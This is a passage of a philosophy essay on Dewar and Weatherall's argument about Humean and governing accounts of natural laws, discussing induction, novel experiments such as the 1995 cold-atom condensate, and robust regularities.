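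Dewar and Weatherall anticipate a similar argument. They object that for a Humean, saying that the law is true already includes saying that the experiment will turn out as the law implies, so the law gives Lucy no independent reason to expect that result. This is correct, but she can refute the law without such a reason. She needs one to be confident that a law which has passed every test so far will pass the next, which is again the problem of induction. Dewar and Weatherall rely on Bhogal's argument here. They say that no one has a guarantee that regularities will continue, but that Humeans also deny that anything in the world would make them continue.

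Many experiments also create conditions that are new to the experimenter but have already occurred in nature. Electric currents in the earth's core had been turning compass needles for centuries before Ørsted was born. Dewar and Weatherall suggest that the physicists who searched for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider were in Lucy's position. But cosmic rays have been hitting the earth's atmosphere for billions of years, some with far more energy than the particles in the collider.

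Other experiments probably are new. In 1995 physicists in Colorado cooled rubidium atoms to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than any known place in nature. Many of the atoms settled into the same quantum state, as Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier. A Humean has to say that a simple description which fits everything else was likely to fit this case too. Someone who believes in governing laws can say that the same law governed this case, but also has to assume that the law has no exception for extremely cold atoms. Beebee's question about connections that have held only so far can also be asked about connections that hold only above a certain temperature.

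Dewar and Weatherall, following the philosopher Howard Stein's reading of Newton, propose that we should attribute to the world at least as much structure as successful science needs. They think experimental science needs to assume that regularities in different places and times belong to the same system, and that these regularities are robust, meaning they would still hold if someone changed things slightly. Theories of governing laws, universals and dispositions could all support these assumptions, but Dewar and Weatherall suggest that one could also accept the assumptions by themselves. They do not claim to solve the problem of induction.

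Someone might accept unexplained regularities about what *would* happen as well as what does. She would not be a Humean, because she would believe that some facts about what would happen do not depend on what does happen. She could say that Lucy missed a real discovery, and that the stone would have fallen from a higher bridge whether or not anyone ever dropped one. But if asked why bodies attract one another, she could answer only that they do, and that they would still do so if things were slightly different.
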